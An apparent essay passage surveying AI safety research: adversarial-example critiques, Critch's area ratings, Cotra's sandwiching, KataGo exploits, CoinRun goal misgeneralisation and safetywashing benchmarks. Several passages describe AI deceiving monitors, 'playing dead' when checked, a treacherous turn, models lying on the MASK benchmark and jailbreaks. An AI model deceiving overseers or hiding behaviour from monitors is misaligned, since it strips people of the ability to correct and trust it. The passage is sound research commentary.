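If researchers could solve the inner problem exactly, a low loss would guarantee that no allowed change fools the network on the pictures used to compute it. But solving it exactly is NP-hard in general, so researchers use the best attack they have. A score of 89 per cent therefore means that for 89 of every 100 pictures, these attacks found no change that fooled the network. A better attack can only lower the score. The score also doesn't measure how the network handles changes that break the limit, or pictures unlike those in the test set.

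### Looking for the attacker

By July 2018, well over fifty papers had proposed defences under roughly these rules. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed them in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and asked what sort of attacker would follow such rules. The criticism came from inside the field. Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain, including Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start this line of research.

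Many of the papers imagined an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that self-driving cars miss it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could simply knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works every time. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them down. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches do try to get past programs that recognise copyrighted video, but their viewers also want the stream to get through and don't mind a cropped or re-filmed picture. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attackers needed their changes to be imperceptible.

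They also tested the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on digits, which nobody had yet broken within the set limit on changes to the image. They ignored that limit and changed only the background of each picture, so that any person could still read the digit. The network got every one wrong. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle also worked, usually within about six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

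Later attacks showed that 18 published defences were weaker than reported, even under the official rules. Gilmer and colleagues described a warning sign they called hardness inversion, in which a defence appears to hold up better against an attacker who can see inside the network than against one who cannot. The first attacker can do everything the second can and more, so such a result probably means that the defence was poorly tested.

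Goodfellow and two colleagues had proposed small bounded changes as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would generalise to others. Instead, the best solutions trained directly on the score and did not carry over to other kinds of attack. This was an example of Goodhart's law, like the cleaning robot and its bleach. It was also a small, fairly clear failure of the transfer test, and it occurred within image recognition, before any attempt to transfer to more capable systems.

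Goodfellow disagreed with parts of the review and set out his own view in a short section of it. He argued that an ordinary test set is also unrealistic, since it assumes that there is never an attacker. In one comparison, a hardened network made more mistakes than an undefended one on normal pictures but fewer under attack, so it was the better choice if attackers were present at least 7.1 per cent of the time. He also defended the study of small changes as basic research into how neural networks work. That is a good defence of the science, but it means giving up the claim that these papers were making anything secure.

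How much of this research resulted from the bet is debatable. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defined accidents in a way that left out attackers, and the research had begun two years earlier. Most of those fifty-odd papers would surely have appeared without it. But Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper and had argued for work on catastrophic risk, also co-wrote one of the defence papers in the review. He and his colleagues tried to prove their defence mathematically, which at least avoids the cycle of claims and refutations. If a well-defined problem with a public scoreboard could attract him, it could probably also attract doctoral students who had never worried about catastrophe.

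### What counts as a robustness paper

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked at safety research more broadly. They worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and used its map of the scientific literature, which groups related papers into clusters. The three areas were robustness, interpretability (making a model's workings understandable to people) and reward learning, which includes the human feedback work. Acharya reported that eight clusters contained a significant amount of research in these areas. CSET noted that the three areas did not cover all types of safety work.

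Robustness and reward learning correspond fairly well to distribution shift and scalable oversight on the 2016 list, but side effects and safe exploration did not get areas of their own. CSET also defines robustness very broadly, as concerning the quality and reliability of an AI system's results. That definition would cover both a pedestrian detector for snowy roads and a method for keeping a powerful agent from misbehaving outside the laboratory. A large count under that heading would be evidence that many people work on reliability, which nobody disputes, but it would not help with the direction test.

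### One out of ten

The bluntest version of the complaint came from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 for how much it helps to prevent human extinction or something equally bad. He also scored how neglected each area was, comparing its technical progress with how much he thought the world needed. Here are six of the ten areas.

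| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to distribution shift | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

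Critch called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had deferred to practically nobody in choosing them. His reasons for the scores are more useful than the difference between a 3 and a 4.

He gave two reasons for the rating of 1. Progress on robustness would mostly help companies deploy more AI faster, and people in the field rarely thought at length about society or human values, which he believed left them collectively blind to the consequences of what they were helping to build. He knew of one good exception, a 2018 paper by Thomas Dietterich on robust AI and robust human organisations, which had eight citations two years after it came out.

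Critch's best-known point, that companies need robustness anyway, is part of his rating of how neglected the research is. Companies can't sell a product that breaks whenever conditions change, so he expected them to keep paying for this research regardless of what anyone else did. Robustness therefore does badly on additionality. Whether the research helps is a separate question, though readers tend to confuse the two.

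The first reason for the low mark is hard to apply consistently, because almost anything that makes AI work better will also make it spread faster. Critch expected interpretability to become crucial to product development at many companies, and still gave it an 8. He thought it would stop developers from misjudging their own systems and make it easier to hold developers to account. Most of all, he hoped it might let rival countries check each other's AI well enough to sign treaties. So the two marks differ largely because of where he thinks the danger lies.

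Critch thought that most of the danger would come from many people, companies and AI systems interacting, even if each system did what its owner wanted. He therefore also gave preference learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF, a 1, and gave side effects only a 4. Researchers working on side effects mostly studied accidents, such as a robot breaking its owner's vase. Critch was more concerned about harm to outsiders, especially harm that arises between two systems, where it is hard to say which is responsible. Someone who mainly fears a single AI with the wrong goal, as Bostrom did, could accept all of Critch's reasoning about society and still reverse his rankings.

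Critch makes a better case for robustness with his arithmetic than with his score. Suppose people will carry out some operation, such as handing a task to an AI, a million times, and one failure would be a catastrophe. If each attempt is safe with probability $p$, all of them are safe with probability $p^{1{,}000{,}000}$. For even a 55 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, $p$ has to be about 0.9999994, which means roughly six failures in ten million attempts. Critch asked how anyone could know, after 1,000 successes in a controlled setting, that such an operation was safe when the setting keeps changing.

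Even in a setting that never changes, 1,000 successes in a row only show with reasonable confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and that limit is 5,000 times too high. Critch called this a question about robustness and the main reason to learn about the subject, whose educational value he rated 4 out of 10.

One reply appeared in a newsletter that summarised new work for alignment researchers. Its writer agreed that companies had strong reasons to make AI robust and to get it to do what users want, but disagreed about the ranking. The writer was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope, and so thought the technical problems made up more of the remaining danger. The writer had earlier estimated that if nobody worked, for the sake of the long term, on making AI systems try to do what people want, the chance of an existentially bad failure at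 that task would be 10 per cent. The estimate was that low mainly because of the commercial incentives.

This seems to be the right way to treat the incentives. They are a reason for a lower estimate, but they don't bring it down to zero, and a 10 per cent chance of losing everything is plenty to work on. Companies also have most reason to fix the failures that customers meet and complain about. They have much less reason to fix one that happens once in a million uses, or only in a system more capable than any they sell. (Dan Hendrycks, whose early work on detecting unfamiliar inputs was on Critch's reading list, later argued for robustness explicitly as a way to reduce existential risk.)

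### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, made a milder version of the complaint and proposed an alternative. She divided technical work on long-term risk into three kinds. Pen-and-paper conceptual research addressed the long-term problem directly, but it was vague and few people could make progress on it. Experiments in small artificial games were tidy but might not scale up. Mainstream safety research, including robustness and interpretability, used large realistic networks but rarely studied models with more knowledge than the people supervising them.

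She liked all three, but did not think people worried about catastrophe had a special reason to favor reliability. It seldom dealt with tasks that are hard for humans to judge, a larger academic field already worked on it, and companies had to address it anyway. She also observed that it appealed to people with many different aims, including fairness and opposition to autonomous weapons, so a funder would struggle to tell who aimed to reduce long-term risk. Anyone applying the direction test from outside has the same difficulty.

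She wanted practice at supervising a model that is in some way better than its supervisors. GPT-3's training data, for example, included an enormous amount about illness, and the model could probably have given better medical advice than strangers on the internet. But it had learned to continue text, so it tended to imitate the strangers. The challenge was for people who weren't doctors to get its best advice and to know that they had.

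This needs a way to check the result, and "sandwiching" provides one. The model is better at the task than one group of people but worse than another. One of Cotra's examples uses short programming puzzles.

1. Expert programmers train a model with their demonstrations and feedback. This sets the standard.
2. People who cannot program try to train a model to the same standard. They can split a puzzle into parts, ask other AI models to explain things, or use any other method that doesn't rely on the experts.
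3. The researchers compare the two models.

With invented numbers, suppose the experts' model solves 80 puzzles out of 100, and a model that the non-programmers train without any help solves 40. If their model solves 70 once they have help, the help has closed

$$\frac{70 - 40}{80 - 40} = 75\%$$

of the gap. The non-programmers stand in for humanity supervising an AI that no one can fully check. The experts stand in for an answer key, which humanity will not have.

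This gets closer to the original worry about oversight than most robustness work did. Like the user of Christiano's party planner, the non-programmers can't judge the result, but here programmers can check it. Companies are also less likely to do this work anyway, because one that wanted a good coding model would hire the programmers.

A commenter compared the plan to a business owner who knows no law working with a lawyer on a contract, and wrote that people have had that problem for centuries without finding a good solution. Cotra accepted that it might be hard, but thought that trying would help produce the missing ideas. She was less sure about the "treacherous turn", which her proposal did not directly address. In a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well until it is in a position to stop. She hoped that small, harmless versions would appear first and that researchers would be ready to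 study them, much as Amodei had hoped in 2017.

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had people answer difficult exam questions, and questions about long passages that they had little time to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. The participants did substantially better than they did without help, and better than the assistant did alone. The result is encouraging, especially since ordinary chat is about the simplest form of help. But the assistant only made mistakes and was not trying to deceive anyone, so some enthusiasts go too far when they describe the result as evidence that weak supervisors can control a stronger, misaligned model.

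The following year, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the weak humans with a small model and trained a much larger model on the small model's answers, which were often wrong. The larger model consistently outperformed the small one, but with the simplest training method it fell well short of how it performed when trained on correct answers.

### Superhuman at Go, and easy to beat

One reply to the critics is that systems may not automatically become more robust as they become more capable. The best evidence comes from Go. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues took KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, and trained a second program solely to beat it. KataGo stayed fixed during this training, so its opponent could keep searching for a weakness. The second program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

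The opponent won by using a trick rather than by playing Go well. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. Strong human players learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without computer help.

A 2024 study tried three defences. The researchers trained KataGo on positions from the known attack, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and built a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but none stopped an attacker newly trained against the defended program. The successful new attacks were mostly variations on the same ring. Go should be an easy case, since it has fixed rules and programs learn it by playing against opponents who are trying to win.

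This bears on alignment because optimisation can also exploit the mistakes of a trained reward model. In the adversarial formula, the attacker searches for a change $\delta$ that makes the network wrong, while RLHF searches for outputs that the reward model scores highly, which can include outputs it scores highly by mistake. The over-optimised Reddit summaries are adversarial examples in this sense, though nobody intended an attack. The penalty for drifting from the original model limits how far the search can go, roughly as $\varepsilon$ does in the adversarial formula. Gilmer and colleagues made the general point in 2018, when they described adversarial robustness as one instance of Goodhart's law.

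The critics were right about most of the papers on small image changes, but the underlying problem may still matter for long-term risk. A very capable AI whose goal comes from a learned reward would exploit the reward's weak points far more heavily than KataGo's opponent exploited KataGo's. The Go defences suggest that patching weak points one at a time may not be enough.

Chatbots also face the kind of realistic attacker that was missing in 2018. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some users try to get round the refusals. These users can type whatever they like and have no reason to keep their changes small, which is much closer to the setting Gilmer and colleagues wanted people to study. However, this is a problem of misuse, and companies have their own obvious reasons to work on it.

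### The coin and the wall

The other reply is that distribution shift includes the catastrophic cases. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, observes that a system's makers would probably not have released it if it had behaved badly in training, so when it behaves badly later, something has usually changed. He applies this to an AI that pretends to share its makers' goals while they are watching. For such a system, the move from supervision to no supervision is itself a distribution shift, and it triggers the dangerous behaviour.

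A definition of distribution shift that covers both snow on a road and a scheming AI may only stretch the term, and it might have the same problem as CSET's definition of robustness. But Plaut's definition leads to experiments, one of which fairly tests the field's usual tools.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and by the end the agent collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent jumped over it and carried on to the right-hand wall, avoiding every gap and enemy on the way. It had learned to reach the wall instead of the coin, and nothing in its training distinguished the two goals. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it is more worrying than ordinary incompetence because the agent remains very good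 at pursuing the wrong goal.

Plaut and his collaborators therefore let the agent ask for help. Once it asked, a mentor who knew the real goal took over for the rest of the level. The agent needed to ask when the coin had moved and otherwise as little as possible, so the researchers tried several methods for detecting unfamiliar situations. The sophisticated detectors from the literature did no better than asking at random.

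Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asked for help whenever it was not confident in its next move. Under the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step, which in effect meant asking when a job was taking suspiciously long. If the probability is 1 per cent, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has about a 39 per cent chance of having asked, while one still going after 300 steps has a 95 per cent chance.

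This result supports both sides. It supports the critics because years of work on detecting unfamiliar images produced methods that could not detect this problem. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than those methods were built to detect. The result also supports the defenders because the failure is real, takes the form that people worried about superintelligence had predicted, and occurs in a game that a student can run. The failure would have fit well in the 2016 paper.

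Plaut points out that the successful rule depends on a lucky feature of the game. Running to the wall does no harm, so the agent has time to notice that the coin is still missing. If the wrong goal were dangerous, the agent might have done the damage long before it asked for help. In a related experiment, researchers tried to deal with risky situations directly by telling language-model agents in their instructions that they could quit, and should do so if they could not rule out harmful consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, the agents' safety rating rose by 0.4 and their helpfulness rating fell by only 0.03.

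Asking for help and quitting both rely on the agent's cooperation. Plaut accepts that an agent that already had the wrong goal would probably hide its uncertainty and not ask. He intends the method to be used during training, to produce an agent that is unsure of its objective and so has a reason to check with people. It is much harder to tell whether training can reliably do that in a highly capable system than whether a detector can notice a misplaced coin.

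## A second attempt, with explicit checks on relevance to catastrophe, 2021 to the present

Five years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, two of its authors, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt, by then at Berkeley, joined Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley and Nicholas Carlini of Google to write a successor with a new list of research problems. Critch and Cotra had already complained that much of the work done in the name of safety would do little to prevent a catastrophe. The new list and Hendrycks's later papers were meant to give researchers problems as easy to start on as those in the 2016 paper, while adding checks that the work was still relevant to the worst risks.

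*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines safety research as machine learning research that makes adopting the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". A long-tail risk is a rare event with very large consequences. The 2016 definition of an accident did not emphasize these risks.

### From five problems to four areas

| Area in 2021 | Examples | Closest problem in 2016 |
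|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Coping with extremely rare events and with attackers | Distribution shift |
| Monitoring | Spotting anomalies, getting honest and well-calibrated answers, finding hidden behaviour | The part of distribution shift about recognising poor performance |
| Alignment | Learning human values, stopping systems from gaming a flawed objective, avoiding unintended consequences | Reward hacking and side effects |
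| External safety, which Hendrycks later called systemic safety | Defending computers against cyber-attacks, giving political leaders better forecasts | None |

Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the separate headings for safe exploration and scalable oversight, though they touched on oversight by suggesting that future systems could verify statements that people can't check in a reasonable time. They also covered attackers, whom the 2016 paper had left out. They advised researchers to move beyond tiny changes to pixels, for much the same reasons as Gilmer and colleagues, since people who write malware, for example, don't need it to look like some harmless program.

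The most important addition is deception. An AI trained to win human approval might learn to deceive people because deception wins approval, and one that plans well might hide the deception from its monitors. Hendrycks and colleagues give a precedent from a much simpler system. A researcher's digital organisms, small self-copying programs, evolved to detect when he was monitoring them. They "played dead" during the check and behaved differently afterwards. This addition brings the list a good deal closer to Bostrom's worry, with an example that a sceptical engineer could accept.

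The 2021 paper also answers the additionality objection. Companies have reasons to make systems fairly robust, but few reasons to prepare for events outside anyone's experience, and competition can lead them to neglect even dangers they know about. Boeing took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with its competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people. This is a good reason to fund work on rare and terrible failures, but a much weaker reason to fund work on pedestrian detection in snow.

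### Two versions of the same argument

In 2022 Hendrycks co-wrote *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts for the Effective Altruism Forum, where most readers already accepted that AI might be an existential risk. One post revisits the 2021 list and explains that the paper was written for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk".

The two versions differ most in how they treat power-seeking. The main text of the 2021 paper never uses the word "existential" and covers power-seeking in one sentence, as a side effect that researchers could try to detect and reduce. The 2022 post gives power-seeking its own section and warns that misaligned systems that seek power could permanently disempower humanity. It reports that only a handful of people were working on the problem and gives it the top rating for importance.

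A doctoral student could cite the academic version in an ordinary conference paper, and a supervisor who thought extinction was science fiction could still approve the project. But readers who know only the public reason for working on a problem will probably choose their next problem for the same reason. Someone who took up anomaly detection to catch computer intruders may move on to detecting credit card fraud, which is useful but not the work Hendrycks hoped for.

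The paper's frankness is also open to question. Its authors left out a reason that mattered to at least one of them because they expected readers to dislike it, and some of those readers may feel misled when they find out. In the paper's defence, the reasons it gives are real, its definition openly mentions long-term risk, and Hendrycks published the rest of the argument publicly on the Effective Altruism Forum within a year. However, the academics most likely to be put off by that argument were also among the least likely to read the forum.

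A better answer was to put the existential argument into research papers. Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) discusses existential risk from the first page and offers a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their own work. Someone who worked for Hendrycks later defended the questionnaire in an online discussion, arguing that it requires a specific explanation, which an author can't adjust to suit each audience.

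### Fifteen questions for a paper

Seven of the questions ask for a written answer. The other eight are checkboxes, where a tick is a warning sign. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in the sheet for five papers, including two of their own. These are their answers, slightly condensed, for another of the five, the paper by Mądry and colleagues on training image classifiers against an attacker.

| Question | Answer for adversarial training |
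|---|---|
| 1. How would the work reduce existential risk? | A powerful AI will look for flaws in its objective as an attacker looks for flaws in a classifier, so objectives should be hard to fool |
| 2. Which dangers does it affect directly? | Flawed objectives, and systems that game them |
| 3. Which indirect factors does it affect? | The cost of safety features; safety culture, by giving the field something to measure |
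| 4. In what future case could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life? | An AI with power over many lives finds a way to score well without doing what people want |
| 5. Are the results fragile, or untested on leading-edge tasks? | No |
| 6. Is it implausible that a system could ever do this much better than people? | **Yes** |
| 7. Does it depend on hand-crafted features, expert supervision or human reliability? | No |
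| 8. Does it trade off strongly against capabilities or profit? | **Yes** |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It makes the network harder to fool while lowering its ordinary accuracy |
| 10. How might it speed up capabilities or bring on the risk? | Related training has improved some language models |
| 11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already study? | No |
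| 12. Does it serve general goals such as classification, reasoning or planning? | No |
| 13. In people, does the skill go closely with general intelligence or education? | No |
| 14. Does the safety come from advancing other capabilities? | No |
| 15. What else is uncertain? | The costs may fall enough for companies to use it |

Question 8 is ticked because a method that makes a product worse may not survive competition unless regulators require it. Question 6 is whether a future AI might make the researcher's contribution obsolete.

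The answer to question 5 is generous, since handwritten digits and small colour photographs were not leading-edge tasks in 2017. The first answer depends entirely on an analogy between a classifier's attacker and an AI that pursues a learned objective. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that limits on pixel changes may be irrelevant to such objectives, but they expect the training method to carry over. A sceptic could reject this expectation, but it is at least stated explicitly.

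The snow-proof pedestrian detector does worse on the sheet. Question 4 is hard to answer convincingly because each car crash harms only a few people, and researchers have to tick question 12 because its list includes classification. The sheet can therefore reveal the kind of drift that the direction test is meant to detect, provided that researchers answer it honestly.

That is a big condition, because nobody grades the answers, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer settles whether a paper is relevant. One alignment researcher predicted online that if many people used such sheets, most would write about safety despite having nothing to say, and would feel pressure to claim that their work helped. The defender replied that people already exploit vague claims and social influence more easily than they could exploit specific questions. Both points seem right. A bad answer on the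 sheet is easier to spot than a vague sentence in an introduction, but only if a reviewer checks.

### Improving safety more than capabilities

Questions 9 to 14 are all based on the requirement that safety work make systems safer than ordinary progress would have. Suppose a researcher wants a classifier to detect unfamiliar pictures. The researcher could build a more accurate classifier, which would probably also detect them a little better, or improve the detector while keeping accuracy the same. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer the second approach because a more capable system can also do more damage. They ask researchers to measure the effects on both safety and capability and report them together.

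They do not ask for a complete solution. They measure reliability in "nines", where a process that succeeds with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines. A success rate of 90 per cent is one nine and 99.99 per cent is four. Critch's operation, which people repeat a million times and which must never fail, needs about 6.2 nines for a 55 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely, so on this view, unlike MIRI's, an imperfect method is worth having.

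Hendrycks and Mazeika criticize RLHF because users prefer smarter models, so training on users' preferences can simply make a model smarter. They would rather researchers taught models about lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, than about which summaries people prefer.

They also reject the argument that safety researchers must advance capabilities to have something realistic to study. They write that many neglected problems need no such advance, and that the rest of the field will build more capable models anyway. Amodei's team at OpenAI, by contrast, had built larger language models partly to test RLHF. Christiano's trouble with weak models gives that approach some support, but it also shows that waiting was possible, since others were likely to build stronger models eventually.

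### How to measure safetywashing

Asking authors whether their work improves safety more than capabilities invites a hopeful answer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a way to measure it. Hendrycks had the idea for the study and was its last author. By safetywashing they mean passing off improvements in capabilities as improvements in safety. They give three ways it happens: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want good publicity, and researchers write grant applications to suit the funder. (Open Philanthropy's staff had noticed the third by 2017.)

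Their method has three steps.

1. They put the scores of many language models on 12 ordinary tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per test. They rescale each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then finds the direction $PC_1$ along which the models differ most, and each model's capabilities score is its row multiplied by that direction, $(B \cdot PC_1)_i$. For 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation across the 12 tests.
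2. They give the same models a safety benchmark, and flip its scale if necessary so that a higher score means safer.
3. They calculate the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. This compares only the order of the models. It is 100 per cent if the more capable model is always the safer one, and −100 per cent if it is always the less safe one.

An invented example with five models and two ordinary tests shows the arithmetic.

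| Model | Maths | Knowledge | Capabilities score | Truthfulness | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2.0 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 45 | −0.5 | 42 | 80 |
| C | 30 | 55 | 0.0 | 38 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 55 | 70 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 2.0 | 70 | 55 |

The maths scores have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so model A's 20 becomes −1.41. Its knowledge score of 40 also becomes −1.41. Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the main direction gives each a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$, and A's capabilities score is $(-1.41 - 1.41)/\sqrt{2} \approx -2$.

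For $n$ models with no ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. On truthfulness, only B and C are out of order, by one place each. The squares add up to 2, and $\rho = 1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, or 90 per cent. On jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to break its rules, the squares add up to 26 and the correlation is −30 per cent. A company could therefore improve its truthfulness score just by training a bigger model, and then announce progress on safety. That would not work for jailbreaks.

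### Which benchmarks rose with capabilities

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Right answers about long passages; researchers use it in oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
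| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less social stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks that people have used on chatbots | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low. The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so TruthfulQA tracks capabilities at least as closely as a typical capabilities test does. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capabilities. The figure for biological weapons is less informative than it looks, since a model that knows more about everything will also know more about dangerous things.

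The image results are awkward for some critics of robustness research. Performance on naturally confusing photographs had a correlation of 97.9 per cent with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to small, deliberate pixel changes had a correlation of −41.8 per cent. The research that Gilmer and colleagues had found unrealistic therefore does well on this measure, because better classifiers don't solve its problem by default. But a problem can persist without mattering much, and Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good.

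Sometimes a small change to a measure removes the problem. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is always 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also includes a term $c(1-c)$ for confidence $c$. This term is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model scores better. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5 per cent with accuracy. Without that term, the remaining calibration error had a correlation of 20.1 per cent.

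### What a correlation leaves out

A benchmark whose scores rise with capabilities may still measure something people need. If all five invented models scored 20 points lower on truthfulness, the correlation would still be 90 per cent, because it depends only on their order. The correlation therefore cannot show whether the best model is good enough, which is the more important question for a failure that must never happen.

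Ren and colleagues reply that if a property improves as models grow, safety researchers should work on problems that growth will not fix. This is sensible advice as long as the trend lasts, but trends can reverse. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had picked up more popular misconceptions, and only later did still larger models do better. A researcher who applied the method early on would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who applied it later.

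The correlation might also partly reflect effort, since a company that can afford a very large model can also afford more safety training. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7 per cent among base models, which have not yet been trained to be assistants. This weakens the objection but does not rule it out.

The verdict on scalable oversight seems the least fair. Oversight researchers use question sets like QuALITY to test whether people do better with an AI's help than without it. The model stays the same in these experiments, so its general ability can't explain the gain. Ren and colleagues answer that norms of controlling for general ability are weak and that later researchers ignore them once a benchmark becomes popular. This happened with corrupted images, where early work controlled for general accuracy and follow-up work gradually stopped doing so. But this objection is about how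 people use the questions, and it doesn't apply to the original experiments.

Ren and colleagues warn most strongly about benchmarks with both a high correlation and a high "slope", but their methods section never mentions slope, as the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a comment on the forum version of the study, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). The term needs a definition because a benchmark can rank models in exactly the order of their capabilities while their scores barely differ, and a company would gain little by advertising such small differences.

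Ren and colleagues go too far in concluding that empirical measurement should replace alignment theory as a guide for safety research. Their study left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency and hidden "trojan" behaviour, and somebody still has to argue in words that a given benchmark captures something dangerous. Even so, its publication at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, suggests that the field was willing to hear that many of its safety scores measured something other than safety.

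### Later use of the method, 2025 and 2026

The next year, the same group followed its own advice with *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which measures honesty separately from knowledge. The benchmark first puts a model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement. It then tests what the model believes by asking about the same fact neutrally, several times. If the first answer contradicts that belief, it counts as a lie. A model that gives a wrong answer it believes loses marks for accuracy but not for honesty.

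Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3 per cent with accuracy and −59.9 per cent with honesty. The share of lies ranged from 27 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. These results match the expectation in the 2022 posts that honesty would not improve with capabilities by default. The posts also recorded the criticism that honesty researchers tend to goad models into lying in contrived situations, and this criticism applies to MASK.

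Researchers have since used MASK for the kind of work the 2021 and 2022 papers proposed. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes adjusting the internal signals of Llama-3.3-70B as it generates text. The model's honesty score rose from 53.6 per cent to between 75.5 and 81.2 per cent, depending on the technique. Model size can't explain the increase, because all the scores came from the same model.

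The correlations are fragile. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Across nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. When they scored the same answers by accuracy on harmless and unsafe records together, the correlation across the 20 models was 0.71. So whether a benchmark looks like safetywashing can depend on which models researchers test and how they score the answers. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 chat models is better than a sample of nine, but it is still not large.

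A low correlation can also mislead. AgentHarm, another benchmark Wang and colleagues used, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and they calculated safety as one minus that amount. The safest of the 18 models on this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that did very badly at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. An agent that tries to do harm and fails scores the same as one that refuses, so weak models may look safe partly because they are incompetent.

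*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks. Several have produced early evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to look for these problems because they get worse as models become more capable. But 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure safety alone, so they can't show whether a safer agent is also less useful.

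None of these correlations reflects how bad a failure is. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 per cent measure safety only as a pass/fail rate, ignoring severity. A model that fails one test in a hundred gets the same score whether the failure is a rude reply or instructions for making a weapon.

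## The objection that the bridge left out present harms, 2020 to the present

Critch, Cotra and Hendrycks all worried that near-term safety research did too little about catastrophe. Researchers who study AI systems already in use objected instead that the 2016 framing explained even today's failures badly, because it treated them as faults in the machine when much of the fault lay with the companies and people around it.

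Raji and Dobbe (2024) wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* at New York University's AI Now Institute around 2020, as a short workshop paper. They matched three of the five 2016 problems to real cases, pairing safe exploration with two fatal car crashes, side effects with a Netflix contest, and scalable oversight with an IBM tool for advising cancer doctors.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator was at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Raji and Dobbe count this as a failure of safe exploration, because Uber was developing its software by testing it around people who had not agreed to the risk.

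Much of the press coverage blamed the software for not recognising a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructed what the software did.

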